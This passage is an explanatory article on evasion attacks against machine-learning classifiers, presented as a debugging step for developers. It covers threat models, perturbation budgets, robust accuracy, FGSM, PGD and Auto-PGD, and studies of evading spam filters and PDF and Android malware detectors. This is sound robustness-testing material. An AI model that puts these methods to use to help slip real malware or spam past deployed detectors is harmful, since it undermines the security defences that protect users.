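# Evasion attacks on deep learning classifiers and the search for adversarial examples as a debugging step

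## What an evasion attack is and why developers search for one

An evasion attack changes an input to a machine-learning classifier so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The attacker changes only the input at the time of use, not the training data or the model. For example, a spammer might add harmless words to an email, a malware author might pad a file, or a researcher might alter the pixels of a photograph too slightly for anyone to see. If the model misclassifies the changed input although its correct label is still clear, the input is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the data or the model during training.

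Developers can run the same attacks on their own model before they release it. This gives them a set of inputs on which the model fails, which they can use to investigate why it fails and how to fix it.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a label. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for the red, green and blue at every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model of tabular records, the list is one row of the table, with values such as income, age and last payment. A malware detector might use counts of the keywords in a file.

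A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers through a series of layers, using weights that it acquired in training, and ends with one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted label. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%, so the label is "cat".

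The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, here −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If the cat and dog scores were swapped, the loss would rise to 1.42 and the predicted label would be wrong.

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number that someone could adjust. Training repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights and changes them slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the *input*, and change the input to increase the loss. The same software does both jobs, which is a large part of why these attacks take little effort.

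Computing that gradient directly requires access to the model's weights. An attack that uses this access is called white-box, and one that relies only on the model's outputs is called black-box. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for the range between. They give testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason to study white-box attacks, since few outsiders know that much about a model. Developers have this access to their own models, and white-box tests are also more informative for them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. Even a black-box attacker knows the task and needs some idea of the features, as Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*. For example, padding a program with code that never runs won't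 evade a detector that relies on the program's behaviour.

### Measuring the change and the damage

Whether a change to an input counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed.

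Shifting every value in the 3,072-number photograph by 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image, produces a change with an ℓ∞ size of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Changing just one colour value at one pixel from 0 to 1 produces a change of size 1 in both norms, which is about thirty times larger than the first change in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2. A search therefore needs both a norm and a limit, called the perturbation budget ε, for its result to be meaningful.

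Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack has done its worst within the budget. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 400 of those 950, clean accuracy is 95% and robust accuracy 55%. Carlini and colleagues write the same idea in terms of the loss:

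$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here x is a test input with correct label y, f is the model, L is the loss, and D is the chosen measure of change. The attacker tries to find the inner maximum, and the outer expectation averages over test inputs. Computing this maximum exactly is usually infeasible because there are too many possible x′. A reported robust accuracy therefore depends on which adversarial examples the attack found, and the true figure can only be the same or lower.

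The outer average also hides differences between inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a developer can't tell from a robust accuracy of 90% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 which inputs are easiest to attack, or how much smaller a change would have been enough to make the classifier mislabel them.

### From spam filters to image networks

Biggio and Roli date the first work in this field to 2004 and call it a misconception that the field began in 2014 with image networks. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) found the misconception still widespread in their twenty-year survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

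In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied naive Bayes, then the standard spam filter, which adds up the evidence from each word for and against spam. They gave a simulated spammer full knowledge of the filter and let it add at most 20 words to each message, starting with the words that were the strongest evidence of legitimate mail. The test corpus came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of these before the spammer changed them and all 481 after it added words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter still missed 408.

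A spam filter of this kind is linear, and some researchers hoped that more complicated models would be harder to fool. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, tested that hope on detectors of malicious PDF files. They took 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 benign ones from the web, and split them at random into training and test halves, five times over. Each file became a list of about 100 keyword counts, since keywords in a PDF mark the type of each embedded object. Deleting an object tends to corrupt the file, but inserting one is easy, so the attack could only raise counts. It solved this problem:

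$$\min_{x}\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max},\quad x^0\le x$$

The function g is the detector's score for "malicious", x⁰ is the original file's counts, and d is the total number of added keywords. The attack used gradient descent on g until the score stopped falling or the number of added keywords reached its limit. The team set each detector to flag 0.5% of benign files by mistake and plotted the share of malicious files it missed as the limit rose from 0 to 50 keywords.

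A linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary, failed on nearly every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. It failed this quickly because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept raising the same most useful count, usually that of the keyword "/Linearized", until that count reached the cap of 100. A support vector machine with a curved boundary took somewhat more additions to evade. Withholding the model from attackers helped little. They could train a substitute on only 100 files of their own, labelled by the target detector, and evade the target almost as often by attacking the substitute.

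The attack initially had much less success against neural networks, only because their scores were nearly flat across large regions and the gradient there was too small to guide it. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack's objective that pulled the counts towards those of known benign files, and the attack began to succeed against the networks too.

The paper already presents the attack as a way for designers to see how each candidate degrades and to make "a more informed model selection", for instance by preferring the detector whose miss rate climbs slowly. Its neural-network result shows the danger in that advice, since a designer who had stopped at the first attack would have picked the network for a strength it did not have. The experiment was also small, and it measured changes to keyword counts rather than to real files. The paper argues that an attacker could easily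 make the same changes in real files by inserting comments or pages, which seems right for this representation. For other features, it can be hard to build a working file that has the altered values.

The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and found them in deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, in the ℓ2 norm, such that the network assigned l to x + r and every pixel stayed within its legal range. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, typical pixel changes of about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read but only reduced accuracy to 51%, so the size of the change cannot explain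 the errors.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs nothing beyond a weighted sum. Let a score be s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let an attacker change each input by at most ε. The most harmful choice is to move every input by the full ε, downwards where its weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. No single input moves far, but every movement pushes the score the same way. If the weights have average size m, the score falls by

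$$\epsilon\, m\, n$$

With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, this comes to 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96.

If every input moves by the same 8/255 but with signs drawn at random, most of the effects on the score cancel. The average shift is zero, and a typical one is ε·m·√n, about 0.017. The harmful pattern shifts the score √n times as much, here about 55 times, although the two patterns have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. Fewer than one random pattern in fifty million would lower the score by even a tenth as much as the harmful pattern does.

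In the earlier example, the cat's logit led the dog's by 1.0. If both logits were linear, the lead would be linear too, and with the weights above a change of 8/255 would cut it to 0.04. A change of 9/255 would flip the label. A photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has four times as many numbers, so at the same ε and weight size the harmful shift quadruples to about 3.9, while the random shift only doubles.

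Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, which they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% when each pixel could move by 0.25 in the harmful direction, although people can still read the digits after this change. Over short distances, a deep network's loss is often close enough to linear that the gradient can be used in place of the weights, and their fast gradient sign method relies on this. This does not establish that linearity is the main reason deep networks are vulnerable, and researchers have proposed other causes.

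### The search as a debugging step

Hall and Burt (2019), in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, define model debugging as understanding and fixing problems in machine-learning models. One of their main methods is sensitivity analysis, which means making up data that seems interesting and seeing what the model predicts. They include adversarial example searches in this method, describing them as systematic searches for rows of data that the model responds to in strange or striking ways. In their example, a search on a credit-card default model found very high predicted risks for customers whose last two payments were low.

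That example involves no attacker, and it may not show a fault, since people who have almost stopped paying may well be about to default. A search for striking outputs gives the developer something to investigate, but someone who knows about lending has to judge whether it is a fault. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a post from the AI company DeepMind, uses a stricter test that programmers will recognise. It defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, meaning what the system is supposed to do. "The label must not change when no pixel moves by more than ε" is a specification, and each adversarial example within that budget is a bug under it. The post shows a photograph of a three-toed sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each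 pixel, the classifier labels it "race car" with equal confidence.

Developers test their models on held-out data that played no part in training. This measures average performance, which rare failures barely change. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. A search instead uses information from the model to guide it toward failures. Kohli and colleagues report that, for agents trained by trial and error, their searches took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or might have missed altogether. Some of those agents matched people on average at finding a goal in a 3D maze, but the search produced surprisingly simple mazes in which they never reached it.

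A search for adversarial examples can show that a failure exists, but not how often users will meet it. Where nobody is attacking, a failure that depends on tiny pixel changes may never come up in practice. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling hardly ever hits, and the linear example shows why. The argument for searching is stronger when the search fails, because chance is unlikely to break a model that a capable adversary cannot. The simple mazes also show that a search can uncover faults that don't depend on finely tuned noise. Where attackers do exist, as in spam and malware, it doesn't matter how rarely random inputs trigger a failure, because attackers will look for it. Biggio and Roli therefore urge designers to simulate attacks and develop countermeasures before deployment, and to repeat the cycle. They warn that the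 classifier that is more accurate on clean test data can be the less robust one under attack.

Developers work in a fixed order. They first write down what would count as a failure, including which changes to the input they will allow and how they know the correct label. They then search for failures using the model's gradients or, if they can't, using queries or a substitute model. If they find few failures, they check whether the search was strong enough to find any. They trace the failures they do find to a cause and repair the model. Then they attack it again, using both the original method and methods they did not use in the repair, and measure clean accuracy again to see how much the repair lowered it.

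## Deciding what counts as a failure

Before starting a search, a developer has to write down what counts as a failure. The main part of this definition is the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that developers need one even when they expect no attacker, because a claim of robustness without a threat model is often either impossible to test or trivially false. The developer also has to choose which inputs to start from and how to count successes. Each of these choices can change whether a model is judged to have failed.

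### Goal, knowledge and starting point

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, so the same model looks more robust against them. For a malware detector, only one kind of error may matter, since the attacker wants malicious files to pass as benign and gains little from the reverse. Someone debugging a model will usually want the untargeted search, because every wrong label is a fault. If some errors are far more harmful than others, a targeted search for those is worth running as well.

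Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A developer may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the model. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

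Searches normally start from test inputs drawn at random, but real attackers can often choose their starting input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of a troll who wants to get any objectionable picture at all onto a social network. If robust accuracy is 90% and attempts succeed independently, a troll with 20 different pictures has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

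### The search problem and the usual budgets

For an input x with correct label y, the search looks for a change δ such that

$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta\in\Delta$$

Here f(x+δ)_c is the model's score for class c, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. A targeted search replaces "≠ y" with "= t", where t is the chosen label. With a norm budget, Δ contains every δ whose norm is at most ε, and x + δ must also be a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1. The developer should choose Δ so that y remains the correct label for every change in Δ, because an automatic search has no other way to determine the correct label.

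Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. They set the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in many more classes. They took these values from earlier researchers, who had chosen them so that the true label should not change. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models from the leaderboard, and the ℓ∞ budgets were still 8/255 and 4/255.

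At 8/255, a mid-grey value of 128 on the 0-to-255 scale can move anywhere between 120 and 136. On a CIFAR-10 picture, this looks like faint coloured grain. A person can usually see it in a smooth area such as sky if the picture is enlarged and next to the original, but a cat is still easy to recognise. Most people would not notice a 4/255 change to a full-size photograph without the original for comparison.

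RobustBench also has an ℓ2 track for CIFAR-10, which limits the perturbation to a norm of 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over all 3,072 values in an image, changes each value by only 2.3 steps out of 255. An attacker can also concentrate it on one pixel and change its red, green and blue values by 74 steps each.

Norms are a poor guide to what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one in any of these norms. If a CIFAR-sized picture has a vertical edge between pure black and pure white, the shift changes a column of 32 pixels from black to white or the reverse. The ℓ∞ change is 1, about 32 times the usual budget, and the ℓ2 change is 9.8, about 20 times the usual budget, so a search within those budgets would exclude the shift.

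### Inputs that have to stay valid

Most combinations of values in a loan record describe no possible loan, whereas any combination of pixel values is still an image. For example, a $12,000 loan over 36 months at 10% a year has a monthly payment of about $387. If a search lowers the payment to $350 and leaves the other three values alone, the resulting record is impossible. A single norm budget also doesn't suit every column. If the developer rescales every column to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 lets income change by 3% of its range, but it also lets a yes-or-no column take the value 0.03, which no real record has.

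Carlini and colleagues note that the size of a change to malware may not matter at all, as long as the program keeps its malicious behaviour. This is hard to ensure because any edit may break the file. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (Li, 2024) describes how attackers either run the altered program in an emulator to check that it still works or change only parts that do nothing, such as bytes after the end of the file. Emulation allows stronger attacks but takes more effort.

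PDF files became a common test case partly because they are easy to alter. Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2019) explain in *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* that a PDF contains a list of its objects and their positions, and that PDF readers ignore any object missing from the list. An attacker can therefore insert unlisted objects that change a detector's counts without affecting what the PDF reader does. A detector that discards unlisted objects before counting would defeat this trick.

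Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, turned such considerations into a general framework. They distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model receives, from the problem space, which contains the real objects, such as apps or documents. They ask anyone who designs an attack on real objects to state four constraints:

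- Available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make, for example adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the object must still do what it did before. Since no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, the framework relies on a suite of tests that both versions must pass.
- Plausibility means that the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
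- Robustness to preprocessing means that the changes must survive whatever the defender does before classification, such as compressing images or stripping dead code from programs.

The same headings apply to a loan application. An applicant can ask for a smaller loan but can't change their age. The altered application must still describe the same borrower, look believable to a loan officer and pass the lender's automatic checks.

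Let z be the original object, T a sequence of edits and φ the function that extracts features, so that x = φ(z). For a chosen wrong label t, the attack solves

$$\min_{T}\; f_t\big(\varphi(T(z))\big) = \min_{T}\; f_t(x+\delta+\eta) \quad \text{subject to the four constraints}$$

where f_t is the highest score of any other class minus the score of t. The attack succeeds when f_t falls below zero. The vector δ is the change that the attacker wanted, and η contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For instance, adding a function call to an app may also require valid parameters and imported libraries, and these alter other features. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and it may help or hurt the attack.

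Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on its features exists within the corresponding limits. The converse does not hold in general, though it does when the attacker can set every feature at will, as with the pixels of a digital image. A developer who finds an adversarial feature vector for a malware detector has therefore found a possible failure, and needs to build a working file to confirm it.

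Attacks remain practical under these constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working pieces of code from benign Android apps into malicious ones. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps, they evaded a leading malware detector and a version of it hardened against evasion. Each adversarial app took a few minutes to generate on average.

### Do small changes matter?

Gilmer and colleagues objected to the standard perturbation budgets on security grounds. They grouped attackers by the inputs an attacker is free to submit and looked for a real example of each kind.

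| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| Any version that keeps the content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed off a screen |
| Anything that does not arouse suspicion | A voicemail that hides a command to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

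The row closest to the standard budgets has no example. Many papers had justified studying small changes by imagining an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that this attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works every time. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets the input wrong anyway. Many defences against small changes lower clean accuracy, which makes this attack more likely to succeed.

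They also tested the handwritten-digit network that was then best defended against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit, which left it perfectly readable. The median number of attempts before the network made an error was six.

In reply, Carlini and colleagues grant that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under a realistic threat model. An attacker who may make large, visible changes may also make small ones, so robustness to small changes is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness to large ones. The small budget also gives a precise test. Gilmer and colleagues themselves acknowledge that it provides correct labels for new inputs automatically, so a program can check thousands of images without human review.

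This reply is convincing for images that an attacker submits as digital files. It is weaker when the attacker has to work through a camera and can't set individual pixels, and weaker still for malware and loan records, where a small change to the features may not correspond to anything real. Even for images, it only supports using the small-budget test as a minimum. A developer who expects attackers should also specify the changes they would plausibly make and search within that set.

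Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote Gilmer's paper, disagreed with part of it. He argued that ordinary test error is also a poor guide to security, because it ignores how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error. He thought developers should estimate how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a repair lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 90% but raises robust accuracy from 0% to 50%. If all errors are equally harmful, the repair is worthwhile once attackers send more than 5/(5 + 50), or about 9%, of the inputs. For one defended model in the paper, the threshold was 7.1%.

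### Choosing a measure of success

Robust accuracy at a fixed budget is the usual measure, but papers differ in how they count. In the earlier example with a robust accuracy of 55%, the attack's success rate is 42% (400 of 950) if the developer counts only images that the model got right to begin with, and 45% (450 of 1,000) otherwise. Carlini and colleagues also describe a measure with no fixed budget, the average size of the smallest change that produces an error:

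$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x':\,f(x')\neq y} D(x,x')\right]$$

In this formula, f(x′) is the predicted label and D is the measure of change. The formula measures how close the model is to failing, whereas a fixed budget tests only whether it fails within that budget.

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, define adversarial risk as the probability that at least one allowed change to a random case produces an error. The set of allowed changes can have any shape that suits the problem, and they suggest trying several shapes to see how the risk varies.

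These choices can matter a great deal in medical imaging. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 earlier publications. Each had used only one chest X-ray dataset, and nine had used only one network architecture. Some had reported that attacks succeeded every time. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked seven models that score an X-ray for 18 diseases, using 5,120 random images from each of three large collections (NIH, CheXpert and PadChest). In the main experiments, the attack took 25 gradient steps and could change each pixel by at most 1/255.

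An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so each model's score was the share of its top k predictions that were among the k correct ones. On NIH images with k = 1, the model trained on NIH data did best, at 13.8%, and the CheXpert model did worst, at 1.6%. With k = 3, the PadChest model led with 34.9%, and the NIH model scored 21.4%. The choice of test images mattered as much as the training data. With k = 1, the NIH model scored 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images. Of two architectures trained on all three collections together, DenseNet did better on NIH images (4.8% against 3.3%) and ResNet did better on PadChest images (11.4% against 8.6%).

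The attacker's goal also changed the results. When Ghamizi and colleagues aimed the attack at diseases that rarely occur with the one the model had predicted, the NIH model's 13.8% fell to about 3%. Under this attack, a model trained on RSNA, a smaller dataset, got none of its top predictions right, yet it had the lowest mean squared error and therefore ranked as the most robust by that metric.

The attack was probably too weak to settle which model is the most robust. When Ghamizi and colleagues raised the budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, accuracy with k = 1 rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because the attacker can always reuse the smaller change. The researchers suspect that 25 steps were too few, so some of the differences between models may come from the attack. A weak attack would not explain the metric reversals, because each metric scored the same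 attacked images.

### How many inputs to test

A robust accuracy measured on a sample has a sampling error. If the share of n randomly chosen inputs that survive the attack is p, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 images and p = 0.5, the square root is 0.0158 and the interval is about 3.1 percentage points either way. With 100 images it is about 10 points, and with 10,000 it is about 1 point. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varies greatly between classes, so it can be low for one class even when the overall figure is high. A developer may therefore want a separate figure for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, but a sample of 1,000 has only about 100 images per class.

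When a developer compares a model before and after a repair, testing both versions on the same images usually narrows the interval for the difference in robust accuracy. If the developer uses 1,000 images before the repair and a different 1,000 afterwards, and robust accuracy is near 50% both times, the interval is about 4.4 points either way, so a gain of 3 points could easily be chance. Suppose instead that the developer tests both versions on the same 1,000 images, and the attack fools only the old version on 60 of them and only the repaired version on 30. The gain is again 3 points, but the interval is only about 1.9 points either way.

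If the search finds no failures in 1,000 inputs, the true failure rate under that attack could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty. These intervals account only for random variation in which inputs the developer sampled. A stronger attack could raise the measured failure rate well beyond them.

### What official texts require

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2) is voluntary guidance. The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A developer can use these categories as headings for a threat model, but the taxonomy doesn't set a budget or pass mark.

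Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which it mentions by name. It does not specify which changes to the input a system must withstand or how often it may fail, and it leaves benchmarks and measurement methods to later work that the European Commission is to encourage. Tekeste and colleagues make the general point that regulations and standards provide no direct technical assurance of robustness.

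Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is now August 2028. The amendment changed the dates much more than the duties, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

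## Searching with the model's gradients

White-box attacks move the input in a direction computed from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They differ in the loss they use and in how far they move the input at each step. Some search for any failure within a fixed limit on the size of the change, and others search for the smallest change that causes a failure.

### The linear case

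Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs "yes" when the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − b is positive. With b = 0.5 and the input (0.6, 0.4), the score is 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a change has to lower the score by 0.5 to reach the boundary between "yes" and "no".

In the ℓ∞ norm, both values can move by the same amount ε. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ reduces the score the most, by 3ε + 2ε = 5ε. The smallest ℓ∞ change is therefore 0.5/5 = 0.10, which gives the input (0.5, 0.5). In the ℓ2 norm, the score falls fastest when each value moves in proportion to its weight, so x₁ moves further than x₂. A move of length r in this direction lowers the score by r√(3² + 2²) = r√13. The smallest ℓ2 change is therefore 0.5/√13, or about 0.14, which gives roughly (0.485, 0.477). This change moves x₁ by 0.115, so it would exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10.

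For any linear score, the distance to the decision boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights (for ℓ∞) or by the Euclidean length of the weights (for ℓ2). *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) extends the ℓ2 rule to ReLU networks, which are exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space. Inside one region, the gradient of the score takes the place of the weights. A single step produces an adversarial example if the region extends far enough and the correct label stays the same over that distance. Often the region ends before the step reaches the decision boundary, and the attack has to recompute the gradient and step again.

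### One step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, spends the whole ℓ∞ budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The attack computes the gradient of the loss L for the correct label y with respect to the input, takes the sign of each entry, and adds ε times that sign to the corresponding input value. If the gradient's first three entries are 0.2, −0.003 and 0, the first value rises by ε, the second falls by ε and the third does not change. The attack then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. For a targeted attack, the developer uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

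FGSM finds the exact most harmful change for logistic regression but only approximates it for neural networks. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, it still caused a neural network to misclassify 89.4% of examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels.

A curved loss can defeat a single step. Let δ be the size of a change in some direction, and suppose that the margin, meaning the lead of the correct class, is

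$$(\delta-0.3)^2-0.01$$

At δ = 0 the margin is 0.08, so the label is correct. The margin is negative only when δ is between 0.2 and 0.4. If the budget is 0.8, FGSM moves the full 0.8 and reaches a margin of 0.24, which is larger than at the start. Steps of 0.1 find a misclassification on the third step. At δ = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the slope shows that the margin falls as δ increases, so each step increases δ, and the margin goes from 0.08 to 0.03, to 0, and then to −0.01.

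This also explains an odd result in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). On some datasets, FGSM could not make a network misclassify every image, even with a very large ε.

### Many steps within a budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

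Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection only requires clipping each pixel. If a pixel started at 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, the attack resets any value above 0.53 to 0.53 and any value below 0.47 to 0.47. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack moves along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer than that.

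Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD at a random point within the budget rather than at the original image, so they could run it several times on the same image and keep any adversarial example they found. Restarting helps because the loss can have many local maxima, where every small step lowers the loss even though a higher point exists elsewhere.

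"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports tests of projected gradient descent (PGD) on two networks trained to resist it. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), 93.2% under one run of 40 PGD steps and 91.8% under one run of 100. With 20 random starts, accuracy fell to 90.4% for 40 steps and 89.3% for 100. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps and 45.8% after 20. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

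PGD's results depend heavily on the step size. In the curved example, a step of 0.8 takes the attack from 0 to 0.8, where the slope reverses, so the next step takes it back to 0 and the cycle repeats forever. A step of 0.001 is too small, because 20 such steps only reach 0.02.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed this choice with Auto-PGD. The user sets only the number of steps. The attack begins with a very large step size of 2ε and halves it when progress is poor. Each update also carries over part of the previous one, which is known as momentum:

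$$z^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^k+\eta\,s^k\big),\qquad x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^k+0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k)+0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\big)$$

In this formula η is the current step size and s^k is the step direction, which for ℓ∞ is the sign of the gradient. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks whether to halve η at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves η if the best loss has not improved since the last check and η did not change at that check. After each halving, the attack returns to the best point found so far.

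In the curved example, halving the step size lets an attack that begins with steps of 0.8 succeed. Steps of 0.4 and 0.2 reach the edges of the failure region, at 0.4 and 0.2, without entering it. A step of 0.1 from either edge then lands on 0.3, in the middle. The large early steps are also useful because they let the attack explore the whole permitted set before it settles in one place.

### Choosing the loss

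Cross-entropy is the usual loss for PGD, but its gradient can vanish when the model is very confident. If p_i is the probability of class i and z_i its logit, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

When p_y is close to 1, every term is close to zero. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 1,000 doesn't change its label for any image, so the model keeps exactly the same adversarial examples. But for the photograph with logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", the probability of "dog" falls to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small to store in the usual number formats. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD does not move.

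This happened when Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network whose developers had trained it with an unusual loss as a defence. PGD on cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 90.2% at 8/255. Dividing the logits by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it further to 2.5%. The rescaling changed the gradients that the attack used but left the network's robustness the same.

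A margin loss avoids the probabilities and works on the logits directly:

$$\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

For the cat photograph this is 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0, and it becomes positive exactly when the label is wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, chose a loss of this kind after comparing seven candidates. The margin loss still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, however, so an extreme scale can cause numerical trouble here as well. Auto-PGD's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale by dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

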